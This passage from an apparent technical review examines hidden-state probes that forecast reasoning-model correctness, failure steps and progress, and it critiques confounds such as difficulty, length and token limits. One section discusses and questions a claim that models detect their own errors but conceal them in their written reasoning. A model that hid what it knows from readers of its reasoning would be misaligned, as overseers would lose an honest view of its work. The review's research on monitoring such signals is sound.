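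After only four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76 percent. The model answered 85.1 percent of the easy problems and 32.1 percent of the hard ones correctly, so always predicting a right answer would be about 59 percent accurate. Given those success rates, a classifier given only the difficulty label would already reach an AUROC of about 0.77, so the results within each group are more informative. At four tokens, the AUROC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, and by 32 tokens it had risen to 0.84 and 0.76. The model got only about 22 of the easy test problems wrong, so the figures for that group are uncertain.

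Probe performance fell at later points in the trace. David attributes this to selection, since short traces drop out as they finish, leaving mostly traces from hard problems. Within each group, performance stayed fairly steady. The same effect can distort any comparison of early and late readings that doesn't use the same traces at every point.

The label is a bigger problem. David stopped every trace at 512 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model, and 566 of the 1,500 traces were unfinished at that point. The success rates imply about 620 wrong answers. If traces that hit the limit counted as wrong, as seems likely, most of the "wrong" labels mean only that the model ran out of tokens. The probe would then mainly predict whether a problem has a short solution. That could be easy to detect after four tokens, but it would be weak evidence of whether the model can solve the problem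 with a normal budget.

### Reading the question alone

The earliest possible forecast uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) made such forecasts for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two instruction-tuned models that write a short chain of thought when prompted but are not reasoning models. For each model they used three sets of math problems: AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), olympiad problems, and Chinese school exercises (cn-k12). They chose problems so that the model solved exactly half, with 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Guessing is therefore right 50 percent of the time, which makes accuracy easier to interpret than in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

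Their probe is a network with three hidden layers, trained separately on each layer of the language model. They also trained it on the first 10 percent of the solution, the first 20 percent, and so on. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and problems | Before the first token | Halfway through | After the full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0 | 60.1 | 69.4 |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4 | 76.5 | 75.9 |
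| Llama, cn-k12 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7 | 65.1 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Mistral, cn-k12 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 71.4 |

On the olympiad problems, the probe does about as well for Llama before the solution starts as when it is complete. The figures in the first column appear to be the best result over all layers on the test set itself, so they are probably a point or two too high. Almost all of the improvement for Mistral on AQuA comes in the last tenth of the solution. Afzal and colleagues found that Mistral's wrong solutions there often end with a claim that the answer options must be mistaken, so the probe may only be detecting this. A text classifier with no access to hidden states also beat chance before the first token on every set, though by less than the probe.

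Afzal and colleagues suggest that an early forecast might mean the model has already done part of the calculation. They tested this by interrupting Llama and asking for the answer at once, on 100 problems per set. On the olympiad set, it answered 19 problems correctly with no chain of thought and 22 when interrupted halfway through its solutions. The full solutions were right about half the time by design. The probe was already 76.5 percent accurate at the halfway point, so a probe can predict that a model will solve a problem long before the model can state the answer. However, the interruption itself may have lowered the scores, since only 33 answers were right even after 99 percent of the solution.

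Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a direction in the hidden states that predicts across subjects whether a model will answer correctly. They ran six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia questions and averaged the hidden states at the end of the question, separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. The probe's weight vector runs from the wrong-answer average to the right-answer average, as in the single-layer version of Liang and colleagues' centroid method. About 160 questions were enough for fairly robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

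The direction learned from trivia also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, and did so better than the two baselines, a classifier trained on embeddings of the question text and the model's own stated confidence. On GSM8K, however, it stayed near chance no matter how many trivia questions it was trained on. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual and arithmetic correctness may have different directions. But the trivia direction worked well on plain sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", where it beat the best baseline by 28 to 39 points of AUROC, so the difficulty seems to lie in word problems that take several steps. At the end of such a question the model has not yet worked through the steps, whereas success on a trivia question depends on whether the model can retrieve the fact.

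Success in math can be predicted from the question to some extent, although the direction taken from trivia did poorly on GSM8K. Afzal and colleagues trained on math and got well above chance. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states from before the first token to predict success on math and coding problems. These probes substantially outperformed predictions from question length and word frequencies. Their estimates of difficulty differed from human ratings and changed with how the model generated its answer. A question-only probe may therefore need training data from the same kind of problem and the same generation settings.

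### Three labels for the same prefix

Most of these studies used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token, so each prefix has only one continuation. Reasoning models usually run with sampling, which makes one graded trace weak evidence of whether a prefix leads to a right answer. Researchers can instead sample several continuations, called rollouts, from the same prefix and label it with the rollout rate, the share that end in a right answer. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared probes trained on final answers, on rollout rates, and on the step at which a trace becomes unrecoverable. They call a prefix unrecoverable if the rollout rate is at most 0.1 there and at every later point in the trace.

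Suppose researchers sample 20 rollouts from each of two prefixes, and 14 from prefix A and 3 from prefix B are right. The three kinds of label would record:

| Label | Prefix A, 14 of 20 right | Prefix B, 3 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer of the original trace | 1 or 0, with 1 more likely | 1 or 0, with 0 more likely |
| Rollout rate | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Unrecoverable | No | No |

If the rates are accurate, there is about a one in four chance (0.30 × 0.85) that the original traces from both prefixes ended in a wrong answer. Both prefixes would then have the same final-answer label, even though the model's chances of success were very different. This noise averages out over many similar prefixes. Subhnil and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a probe trained on final answers learns the chance of success, provided the hidden states retain all the relevant information. Rollout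 rates give more information per prefix but require 20 extra continuations each. They are also noisy, with a standard error of about 0.10 for A and 0.08 for B.

Suppose that A and B are successive prefixes of one trace that ended in a wrong answer. The step between them caused most of the drop in success rate, but 3 of 20 continuations from B still reached the correct answer, so B remains recoverable. The step label would go to a later step, after which the success rate stays at or below 0.1.

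### Finding the step that loses a trace

For the step label, Subhnil and colleagues define the best reachable value at step *t* as the highest success rate at that step or any later one:

V*(t) = max of V(t′) over all t′ ≥ t

The trace is lost at the first step where V* is at most 0.1. For example, if eight rollouts from each of five successive prefixes, starting with the question alone (step 0), give 5, 0, 2, 0 and 0 right answers, the best reachable values (V*) are 0.63, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, so the trace is lost at step 3. A rule that picked the first prefix with the lowest success rate would choose step 1, but this trace recovered after that step. The two rules agree on only 15 percent of such traces for the 4-billion-parameter model that Subhnil and colleagues studied and 13 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one.

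Subhnil and colleagues gave both Qwen3 models 35,854 hard math problems and sampled at least four traces per problem, 144,000 for each model. They split the traces into steps of at least 400 tokens and ran 8 or 16 rollouts from about 60 percent of the steps in every trace with a wrong answer. They sorted these traces into three types. A capability gap is unrecoverable from the question onward, a PIT becomes unrecoverable partway, and a near miss still had a fair chance of success at the last prefix they tested. For the smaller model, 56 percent of the wrong traces were capability gaps, 39 percent were PITs and 5 percent were near misses. For the larger model, the shares were 53, 38 and 9 percent.

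These types depend on how they were measured. If a prefix has a true success rate of 0.15, eight independent rollouts will all fail about 27 percent of the time, which could make a recoverable prefix look lost. Each rollout was also limited to 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could run to about 16,000, so some problems may count as capability gaps only because the rollouts were too short.

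After a wrong answer, another attempt may well succeed if the failure was a near miss or a PIT, but is unlikely to help with a capability gap. For a PIT, returning to the step before the loss would take less computation than starting again.

The probe trained on final answers predicted whether a trace would end correctly with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, only 0.03 to 0.04 above a classifier that read features of the text. Its calibration was good overall, but it failed on most of the wrong traces. For the larger model, at a cutoff of 0.5, it rated 80 percent of capability gaps and 81 percent of PITs as probably right, compared with 47 percent of near misses. Calibration can be good overall despite such errors because only 17 percent of that model's traces were wrong. One possible explanation for the errors is that a model that took a wrong turn early has often settled on an answer by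 the end, so its hidden states look much like those after a correct solution. In a near miss, the model may still be undecided.

A probe trained on rollout rates for the wrong traces tended to score near misses above PITs, the reverse of the probe trained on final answers. For the larger model, the probability that a random PIT scored higher than a random near miss was 0.76 for the probe trained on final answers and 0.40 for this one. The reversal may not be due to the better labels alone, because the probes also differed in which steps they could read, how they weighted those steps and how long they trained. In addition, a near miss by definition has a rollout rate above 0.1 at its last tested prefix and a PIT does not, so a probe that fits these rates will score near misses higher. The probe trained on rollout rates was slightly worse overall at predicting the final answer.

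The step where a trace is lost tends to come late, at a median of 70 percent of the way through for the smaller model and 75 percent for the larger one. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared each probe for locating this step with a simple baseline that always guesses a step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. A guess counts as a hit if it falls within two steps of the labeled one. The table gives average hit rates in percent for probes that read only hidden states.

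| What the probe trained on | Model | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 4 billion | 30.4 | 48.1 |
| Rollout rates | 4 billion | 36.4 | 48.1 |
| Rollout rates | 8 billion | 42.9 | 50.3 |
| The step itself | 4 billion | 46.3 | 46.9 |

No single probe beat the rule. The probe trained on the step itself came closest but lost in all ten training runs, even though it read the whole finished trace, which is an easier task than raising an alarm while the model is writing. An average of five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training setting, but under another the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The probe trained on rollout rates also predicted those rates poorly, with a larger average error for both models than always predicting zero.

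Part of the difficulty may be unavoidable for a probe that reads only the prefix, because whether a step has lost the trace depends on the success rates at later steps, which depend on tokens the model has not yet sampled. Subhnil and colleagues prove that no probe can exactly recover the best reachable value when the prefix does not determine it, but they did not measure how often this happens. This limit cannot explain the failure of the probe that saw finished traces.

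Two flaws in the data may explain some of that failure. An indexing error meant that the stored hidden states came from earlier tokens than intended, and in about half of the traces the state meant for the final step came from a previous step. The labels are also unreliable, since the types assigned from two collections of rollouts differed for 84 of the 815 traces they shared. Subhnil and colleagues suspect the labels more than the indexing error, and they do not rule out that a better probe could find the step.

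Rollouts can directly locate the step where a trace is lost. Subhnil and colleagues simulated a search that tests every second step and then narrows down the interval where the loss occurs. The search came within two steps of the labeled step in 80 percent of cases, but this figure is not comparable with the probes' hit rates because the search used the same stored rollouts that defined the labels. It tested 6.6 prefixes per trace on average, with 4 or 8 rollouts at each, so diagnosing one wrong answer would take roughly 26 to 53 extra continuations.

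## Checking that a probe reads more than difficulty, length or wording

A probe can score well by recognizing hard questions, without tracking the reasoning. It can also use the number of tokens so far or the words the model has written, because the hidden states reflect both and both correlate with success or failure. At least five explanations other than tracking the reasoning can account for a high score, and each needs its own test.

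| Rival explanation | Why it raises the score | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Hard questions get more wrong answers, and the hidden states encode the question | Compare right and wrong attempts at the same question |
| Length | Models fail more often on long traces | Read every trace after the same number of tokens, and score length on its own |
| Stated answer | The trace already contains an answer, so the probe only has to check it | Cut every trace before its first answer |
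| Wording | Hesitant or hasty phrases give the outcome away | Train a good text classifier on the same tokens |
| Token limit | Unfinished traces count as wrong, so "wrong" partly means "long" | Raise the limit and grade again |

Few studies run all of these tests. The November 2026 version of Kirin's preprint on a small reasoning model runs nearly all of them, partly because several of the tests overturned claims in earlier versions.

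### A probe that sees only difficulty

Suppose a test set has ten easy and ten hard questions, and a model attempts each one ten times. It gets nine attempts right on every easy question and three on every hard one. A probe that detects only difficulty gives every attempt a score of 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.3 on the hard ones.

Suppose a probe scores attempts only by question difficulty. With 120 right and 80 wrong attempts, there are 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. The probe ranks 6,300 pairs correctly because the right attempt is at an easy question and the wrong one at a hard question. It gives equal scores in 3,000 pairs where both questions are equally hard, and ranks the other 300 in the wrong order. Its AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600, or 0.81, and its calibration is perfect. But among attempts at the same question, every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5.

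The AUROC across questions also barely measures whether a probe can tell attempts at the same question apart, because only 300 of the 9,600 pairs compare such attempts. If the probe ranked all 300 correctly, its AUROC would rise only from 0.81 to 0.83.

A probe that detects only question difficulty can still be useful, for example for sending hard questions to a larger model. But it can't choose between several attempts at the same question or show that a particular trace has gone wrong.

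Testing a probe on new questions does not rule out that it reads difficulty, since it can learn what hard questions look like in general. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.88 for three models after the first fifth of the response, with no question in both the training and the test data. The study had only three attempts at each of 86 questions, and for most questions the attempts were all right or all wrong, which left little data for comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question. Sorting problems into an easy and a hard group, as David did, removes only part of the effect of difficulty, because difficulty still varies within each group.

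### Reading the trace before it states an answer

Kirin's 2.6-billion-parameter model, Ouro-RLTT, runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The probe takes three layers from each pass and averages each layer's hidden states over the tokens it reads, which gives 24,576 numbers. It compresses these to a few combinations (16 in the main test) and fits a linear classifier to them. The main task consists of synthetic logic questions that give facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Each question requires a chain of two to four rules, and Kirin calls the length of the chain the proof depth. The model made four attempts at each question.

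Earlier versions of the study cut each trace at the line where the model writes its final answer, and described the result as a prediction made before the answer. On 680 questions, the hidden states raised the AUROC to 0.763, from 0.652 for surface features such as length and token confidence (the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote). Kirin later checked 1,557 of these traces and found that 56 percent stated the correct conclusion before the cut, so the probe could have been checking a stated answer instead of predicting one. In one trace, the model reasons that a valve must be closed and writes that the statement is therefore true before starting its answer line.

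For a fairer test, Kirin generated attempts at 599 new questions and wrote a program to detect stated answers, fixing its rules before any data existed. The probe read only the first 48 tokens of each attempt, the longest prefix at which at least 75 percent of the training attempts had not yet stated an answer. Choosing this cut did not involve the labels. Among held-out attempts with no answer by then, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence. The length so far cannot explain the result because every prefix has the same length. The test included only 45 wrong attempts out of 412, so the advantage of 0.243 is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.129 to 0.365.

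Difficulty explains a good part of the probe's performance. Proof depth and prompt length alone reached an AUROC of 0.686. When Kirin added them to token confidence, the hidden states raised the AUROC over that baseline by only 0.073, with an interval that includes zero. The earlier combined probe could not show this because it compressed the few surface features together with 24,576 hidden-state values. The surface features got almost no weight, so the probe behaved like one on hidden states alone.

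Kirin ran these difficulty checks after seeing the first result, then repeated the test on 1,164 new questions with the analysis fixed in advance. The baseline now contained token confidence and six facts about the question, including its proof depth, its number of rules and which option was correct. Controlling for the correct option is unusual, since it isn't known in practice, but Kirin included it because the hidden states after 48 tokens already carry information about it. In the first set, a probe trained to predict the model's choice picked the correct option for 70 percent of the attempts that ended wrong, and the option the model chose for only 17 percent.

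This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval excludes zero depends on the arbitrary order in which the software sorts questions into groups for cross-validation. Kirin tried 31 random orders, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them. A few simple facts about a question predict success about as well as the hidden states do. The combination does somewhat better, so the two probably don't contain exactly the same information, but the test is too small to settle this.

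### Two attempts at the same question

Kirin then compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, so difficulty was equal. In the second set, the probe scored the right attempt higher in 74 percent of 73 held-out pairs, with an interval from 64 to 83 percent. Token confidence and the question features together reached 52 percent. Kirin also trained several probes, each on part of the questions, and scored every attempt with a probe that had not been trained on its question. This gave 237 pairs, and the right attempt scored higher in 71 percent of them. The probe's signal on this task therefore reflects more than difficulty.

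The signal may still come from the wording. To test this, Kirin trained three text classifiers on the prompt and the same 48 tokens. The simplest uses TF-IDF, which counts words and short strings of characters and gives more weight to rare ones. The other two, DeBERTa-v3-large (built for classifying text) and Qwen2.5-1.5B, are language models fine-tuned for the task. The table shows AUROCs, with a dash where Kirin gives no figure.

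| What predicts correctness | First set, across questions | Second set, across questions | Second set, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.530 | – |
| Confidence and question features | – | 0.681 | 0.52 |
| TF-IDF | 0.641 | – | 0.75 |
| DeBERTa | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 | 0.651 | 0.616 |

The best text classifiers do about as well as the probe, and on pairs from the same question even TF-IDF does. The scores in the first column are less stable than they seem. Kirin relabeled each attempt by its first final answer instead of its last, which changed 77 of 1,745 labels. DeBERTa's score fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose slightly to 0.777. With so few wrong attempts, changing a few labels can change which method scores higher. The second set used the new labels from the start,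 so the similar scores of DeBERTa and the probe there are better evidence.

Both seem to detect haste, at least in part. In 78 percent of the 237 pairs, the wrong attempt gave its final answer earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76 percent of those pairs correctly but only 52 percent of the others. This is consistent with the model rushing toward wrong answers, which can show in the first 48 tokens. Haste is a real property of an attempt, but a probe that relies on it would fail on tasks where quick answers are no less accurate than slow ones.

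GSM8K may be such a task. Answer timing hardly separates right from wrong attempts there, and the probe ranked 53 percent of 253 pairs correctly, indistinguishable from chance. On a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it ranked 57 percent of 102 logic pairs correctly, again with an interval that includes chance. The evidence for a signal within questions therefore comes from one task and one model, whose weights are not public.

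Even a signal that survives these tests may add little in practice. Once all four attempts at a question are finished, the share that agree on an answer already predicts correctness well. Kirin built a baseline from this share, each attempt's length and confidence, and the question features. Adding the early probe did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to trust. The probe's advantage is that it can be read after 48 tokens.

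### Errors that inflate a score

Kirin describes several mistakes from earlier work on the same model, and they make a useful checklist because none of them is exotic.

The first problem is leakage, where rows from one question end up in both the training and the test data. Kirin had built several rows from each question and split the rows at random, so a probe could recognize test questions it had already seen. Leakage also occurred in a separate task, in which a probe ranked candidate answers. There, 195 math questions shared ID numbers with other questions and ended up on both sides of the split unnoticed. The probe picked the best candidate 66.9 percent of the time on that split and 62.7 percent on one without those questions. A change in how Kirin scored ties explains less than one percentage point of the drop.

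Leakage can distort a conclusion even when it barely changes the main score. Subhnil and colleagues trained their final-answer-label probe once with a split by problem and once with a random split of traces, in which 97.6 percent of the validation traces shared a problem with a training trace. For the smaller model, the AUROC was 0.814 with the problem split and 0.817 with the random split. But the probe missed traces lost partway more often than near misses, and this difference, measured after controls, rose from 0.037 with the problem split to 0.085 with the random split. They had decided in advance to count only differences above 0.08 as an effect, so they would have reported an effect only with the random split.

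Position bias affects probes that compare two candidates. Kirin trained one with the candidates in random order but always put the better candidate first in the test, and the probe had learned to favor the first position. Scoring both orders fixes this, as does using a formula that treats the candidates alike. Kirin's later probe computes w · (h_A − h_B) with no constant, so swapping the candidates only flips the sign.

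Where the text is cut can also depend on the correctness label. In the first GSM8K test, Kirin kept the answer out of the probe's input by ending the text at the final-answer marker or just before the correct number first appeared, whichever came first. In the counting example, where the answer is 46, a correct trace would stop abruptly after "both ends count, so add one:", while a trace that never reaches 46 would run on to the marker. The probe could then learn to associate an early cut with a correct answer.

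A token limit can cause correct answers to be labeled wrong. With at most 224 new tokens per attempt, 60.6 percent of the GSM8K answers counted as correct, compared with 94.2 percent at 448 tokens. The second figure leaves out attempts with no readable answer, so the two are not quite comparable. Kirin also counted the mislabeled attempts directly and found that 747 of 2,400 attempts (31 percent) were right but had been marked wrong. A probe trained on the old labels would have had the same problem as David's, whose "wrong" traces were probably mostly unfinished.

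Some labeling errors have little effect. Subhnil and colleagues used a grader that marked some correct answers as wrong, for instance when the model wrote "true" where the key said "yes". Fixing these labels changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.004. Errors caused by a token limit matter more because they correlate with length and difficulty, which a probe can easily detect.

A probe that scores finished attempts can also rely on their format. Kirin used a probe to choose one of four attempts at each question. On the 39 questions with both right and wrong attempts, it chose a right one 34 times, against 23 expected by chance. A rule that used only features such as length and the presence of a final-answer line succeeded 35 times. In 26 of the 39 groups, every attempt with a readable answer was right. On 32 questions where all the attempts had readable answers, the probe chose correctly 27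 times and the rule 24 times, too small a difference to mean much.

Controls can also be too strong. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter model, and reached 100 percent accuracy. After they removed whatever the hidden states shared with the source of the question, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probes detected the format. But each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the source also removes the label, and a linear probe could hardly do better than chance afterwards. The experiment shows that the original score isn't evidence that the probes detected reasoning, but it can't show that the hidden states lack information about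 reasoning. Testing that would require several benchmarks for each kind of reasoning.

Finally, choosing the best layer by its score on the test data inflates the result, as it probably did for Afzal and colleagues. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this with nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer within the training data and uses the test data only once.

### Hidden error awareness and its evidence

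Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report much stronger results in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained linear probes on the last token of complete solutions to competition math problems, testing eight ordinary models and one distilled reasoning model. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe detected wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95. They report 0.59 for a text classifier and conclude that models detect their own errors but conceal them in the text.

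The probe's AUROC of 0.95 was measured on the whole solution, including the answer, while the TF-IDF text classifier's 0.59 was measured on the first step only. On the first step alone, the probe's AUROC was 0.787, so the gap between the two on the same step is 0.20, not 0.36. Yuan and colleagues use 0.20 when they state the size of the gap, but their abstract gives the 0.59 right after the 0.95 and describes it as a result on the same data.

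Even the smaller gap is uncertain. The probe's first-step score is reported for 89 solutions, with an interval from 0.634 to 0.840, but the comparison with the text classifier lists 200 solutions. In the table with 89 solutions, the full-solution probe has an AUROC of 0.80, although the headline figure for the same model is 0.95.

The model's stated confidence is a weak baseline for a probe. Asked to rate its answers from 1 to 5, the model gave wrong solutions an average of 4.55 and right ones 4.87. Ranking solutions by these ratings gave an AUROC of 0.674, which is poor but better than chance. Agreement among five sampled answers was a stronger baseline, with an AUROC of 0.823. It requires five times as much generation, but a probe has to beat it to show that hidden states add something.

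The evidence is also mixed across models. Yuan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.9 for five of nine models, but those results come from cross-validation on the same 100 training problems they used to choose the layer. When they tested five models on 200 separate problems, the AUROCs were 0.72, 0.74, 0.81, 0.85 and 0.96. The smallest model's AUROC fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.72.

To check for difficulty, they sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems from each of four models, then compared the probe's error scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Between 13 and 24 problems per model had both kinds of solution. Their table lists Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, as 0.55, 0.63, 0.13 and 0.69, which doesn't match the range of 0.55 to 0.83 in their text. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the tabulated values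 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.65, 0.67, 0.54 and 0.69. For the reasoning model the difference was in the wrong direction, though with only 14 usable problems this could easily be chance. Within a problem, the signal is thus far weaker than 0.95 and no stronger than the one Kirin found.

The probes may also be detecting whether a solution was finished. Yuan and colleagues list a limit of 512 new tokens for chains of thought and 1,024 for full outputs. Their 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved only 33 percent of the problems, while the 3-billion-parameter version solved 53 percent. One would expect the reverse, so the larger model may often have run out of tokens or written answers that the grader could not read. Unfinished solutions would be easy to detect from the last token's hidden state, because they end in the middle of a calculation instead of with an answer. The probe for the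 72-billion-parameter model had the highest AUROC of all, 0.977. Yuan and colleagues do not report how many solutions were unfinished, but they could check this suspicion by counting them.

### Weak and strong text baselines

Yuan and colleagues find that the text conceals the signal, while Kirin finds that much of it can be read there. The choice of text classifier probably accounts for much of this disagreement. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 liters of milk a day, and the question asks for a week's total. The model computes 260 liters a day, multiplies by 30 instead of 7, and rates its confidence 5 out of 5. They present this as an error without surface cues. TF-IDF could not detect it because it only counts words, but any attentive reader would notice that a week doesn't have 30 days.

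A probe's advantage over a text classifier cannot show that information is missing from the text, because the tokens up to a given point completely determine the hidden states there. Someone with the prompt, the trace and a copy of the model could recompute those states exactly and apply the same probe. In principle, the text therefore always contains whatever the probe reads. The size of the gap depends on how good the text classifier is, and a stronger one may close it.

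Whether a probe appears to read more than wording can depend on which text baseline it is compared with. In Kirin's first set, the probe beat TF-IDF by 0.118, with an interval well above zero, but tied with DeBERTa. Subhnil and colleagues summarized each trace with eleven text features, such as the frequency of backtracking sentences, and fitted two classifiers to them. They decided beforehand that a probe had to beat the best baseline by at least 0.05 to count as using information from the hidden states.

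| Model | Probe | Logistic regression on text features | Boosted trees on the same features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.814 | 0.755 | 0.778 |
| 8 billion | 0.809 | 0.738 | 0.773 |

The probe leads logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, by 0.06 to 0.07, which would pass. It leads boosted trees, which combine many small decision rules, by about 0.04, which fails. Both classifiers use the same features, so the difference in verdict comes from the choice of classifier. Removing the effects of trace length, difficulty and three other variables from the probe's scores lowered the AUROC to 0.729 and 0.722. Some signal remains, but this adjustment would also lower the AUROC of a probe that had correctly learned that models fail hard problems more often.

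The strongest baseline for a probe may not use the text at all. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe for a different target, whether a model's answers to physics questions depend on a misleading shortcut. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a TF-IDF classifier, but only 0.033 higher than that of a classifier fitted to entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predicted probabilities are. The interval for the second difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe may be no better than the entropy classifier.

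A strong model can still be a weak baseline. Kirin's fine-tuned Qwen classifier reached only 0.552 on the first set, while DeBERTa reached 0.770 on the same tokens. Compared with Qwen alone, the probe would have seemed to have a large advantage. It is safer to train several text classifiers and compare the probe with the best one.

A probe that only ties with a good text classifier can still be useful. It adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the hidden states, whereas a second language model has to read the whole trace. But a tie weakens the claim that the model represents something it does not write down. This is fairly good news for supervision, because an overseer without access to the activations could find the same warning signs.

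### A protocol for checking a probing claim

The order matters, because an error in the labels or the split makes every later comparison meaningless.

1. Count the traces that hit the token limit or have no readable answer. Raise the limit on a sample, grade it again, and check some labels by hand.
2. Decide where the probe reads by a rule that ignores the labels. If the claim is about prediction, make sure that no answer appears before that point, and read some of the prefixes to confirm it.
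3. Split the data by question and look for duplicates. Choose the layer and all other settings within the training data.
4. Score the simple baselines on the same test cases: length, token confidence, question features and, if several attempts are available, their agreement. Then measure what the hidden states add to all of them together.
5. Train at least two text classifiers, one of them a fine-tuned language model, on exactly the tokens that the probe reads. Compare the probe with the better one.
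6. Compare right and wrong attempts at the same question, and report how many questions had both.
7. Set the smallest difference that would matter before looking at the results. Compute intervals by resampling questions, not attempts, and report the number of wrong answers.
8. Repeat the test on a second task and a second model.

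## Estimating how far along a trace is

Length was one of several rival explanations for a correctness probe's score. For a progress probe it is the main one, because the target is itself one length divided by another. The token at position j in a trace of N tokens gets the label

p = j / N

so token 1,000 of a 4,000-token trace has the label 0.25. This labeling needs no answer key and no grading model, and it treats right and wrong traces alike. It does need a finished trace, so traces that hit a token limit have no valid label.

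### Fitting the thinking progress vector

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, trained such a probe on two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 32 and 8 billion parameters. They drew 30 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500 (500 problems taken from MATH) and had each model write five traces per problem. For every token in a trace they recorded the last layer's hidden state h and paired it with its label. About 80 percent of the traces went into training, and all traces for one problem stayed on the same side of the split, which leaves roughly 24 problems for training and 6 for testing. (Their appendix gives 80 training problems for MATH-500.) They then fitted the weight vector θ that minimizes the squared error over all training tokens:

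Loss = Σ (θ · h − p)²

The fitted θ is the thinking progress vector (TPV). A token with a reading of 0.45 and a true label of 0.40 adds 0.0025 to the loss.

A two-layer network did no better than the linear probe, so Eisenstadt and colleagues kept the probe. Its readings fluctuate from token to token, and two changes that use earlier tokens helped. The first, exponential smoothing, takes a weighted average of each new reading and the running value. If the new reading has a weight of 0.1, a running value of 0.40 and a new reading of 0.60 give a smoothed value of 0.42. The second is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that reads the hidden states in order and carries a memory from one token to the next. Trained on MATH-500, the GRU had a lower error than the linear probe both on new MATH-500 problems and on GSM8K, which neither was trained on. The GRU's error was somewhat higher on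 GSM8K than on MATH-500.

Eisenstadt and colleagues show these errors only in charts and describe them as low. Always guessing 0.5 would give a mean squared error of only 0.083, but they compare their probes with each other and not with that guess or a token count. The omission matters most for the GRU, because it reads one hidden state per token and can learn to count tokens. Part of its advantage may come from counting.

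A progress reading can also be converted into an estimate of total length, so a reading of 0.25 at token 1,000 gives 4,000 tokens. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) uses the TPV as a baseline for predicting output length and reports lower errors for its own method, on chat data and on a harder benchmark that includes reasoning. Early in a trace, a small change in the reading greatly changes the estimate. At token 100, a reading of 0.02 gives 5,000 tokens and a reading of 0.04 gives 2,500.

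### Ten buckets and 25,000 problems

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, ran a much larger test. They gave about 25,000 math problems to three small reasoning models and collected one trace per problem from each. They divided the progress scale into ten equal buckets and trained linear probes at an early, a middle and a late layer to predict the correct bucket. They held out traces longer than 16,000 tokens to test whether the probes work on longer traces.

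The middle layer gave the best results on ordinary traces. The table shows its probes, with the average miss counted in buckets.

| Model | Accuracy, up to 16,000 tokens | Average miss | Accuracy, longer traces | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 1.57 | 13.1% | 2.95 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 1.43 | 25.2% | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 1.09 | 21.2% | 2.02 |

Adding the hidden states from the end of the question made the middle-layer probes slightly worse on ordinary traces, with accuracies of 29 to 35 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

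Accuracy understates how well the probes do on ordinary traces, where their predictions are usually off by no more than a bucket or two, and overstates how well they do on long ones. On long traces, the DeepScaleR probe did worse than always guessing the fifth bucket, which misses by 2.5 buckets on average. Eisenstadt and colleagues found a low error at every trace length, but their training and test traces came from the same kind of problems, so there was no comparable jump in length between them.

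### What a token counter can achieve

Neither result requires the model to have any sense of how close it is to a solution. Suppose that half of a model's traces have 2,000 tokens and half have 4,000, and that a predictor's only input is the number of tokens written so far. After token 2,000, only the long traces remain, so the predictor can calculate progress exactly. Before that, progress at token k is either k/2,000 or k/4,000, and any prediction between the two has the same average error. The mean absolute error over all tokens is 0.083, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 0.5. If the predictor always assumes that the trace is long, it picks the correct one of ten progress buckets for 70 percent of the tokens.

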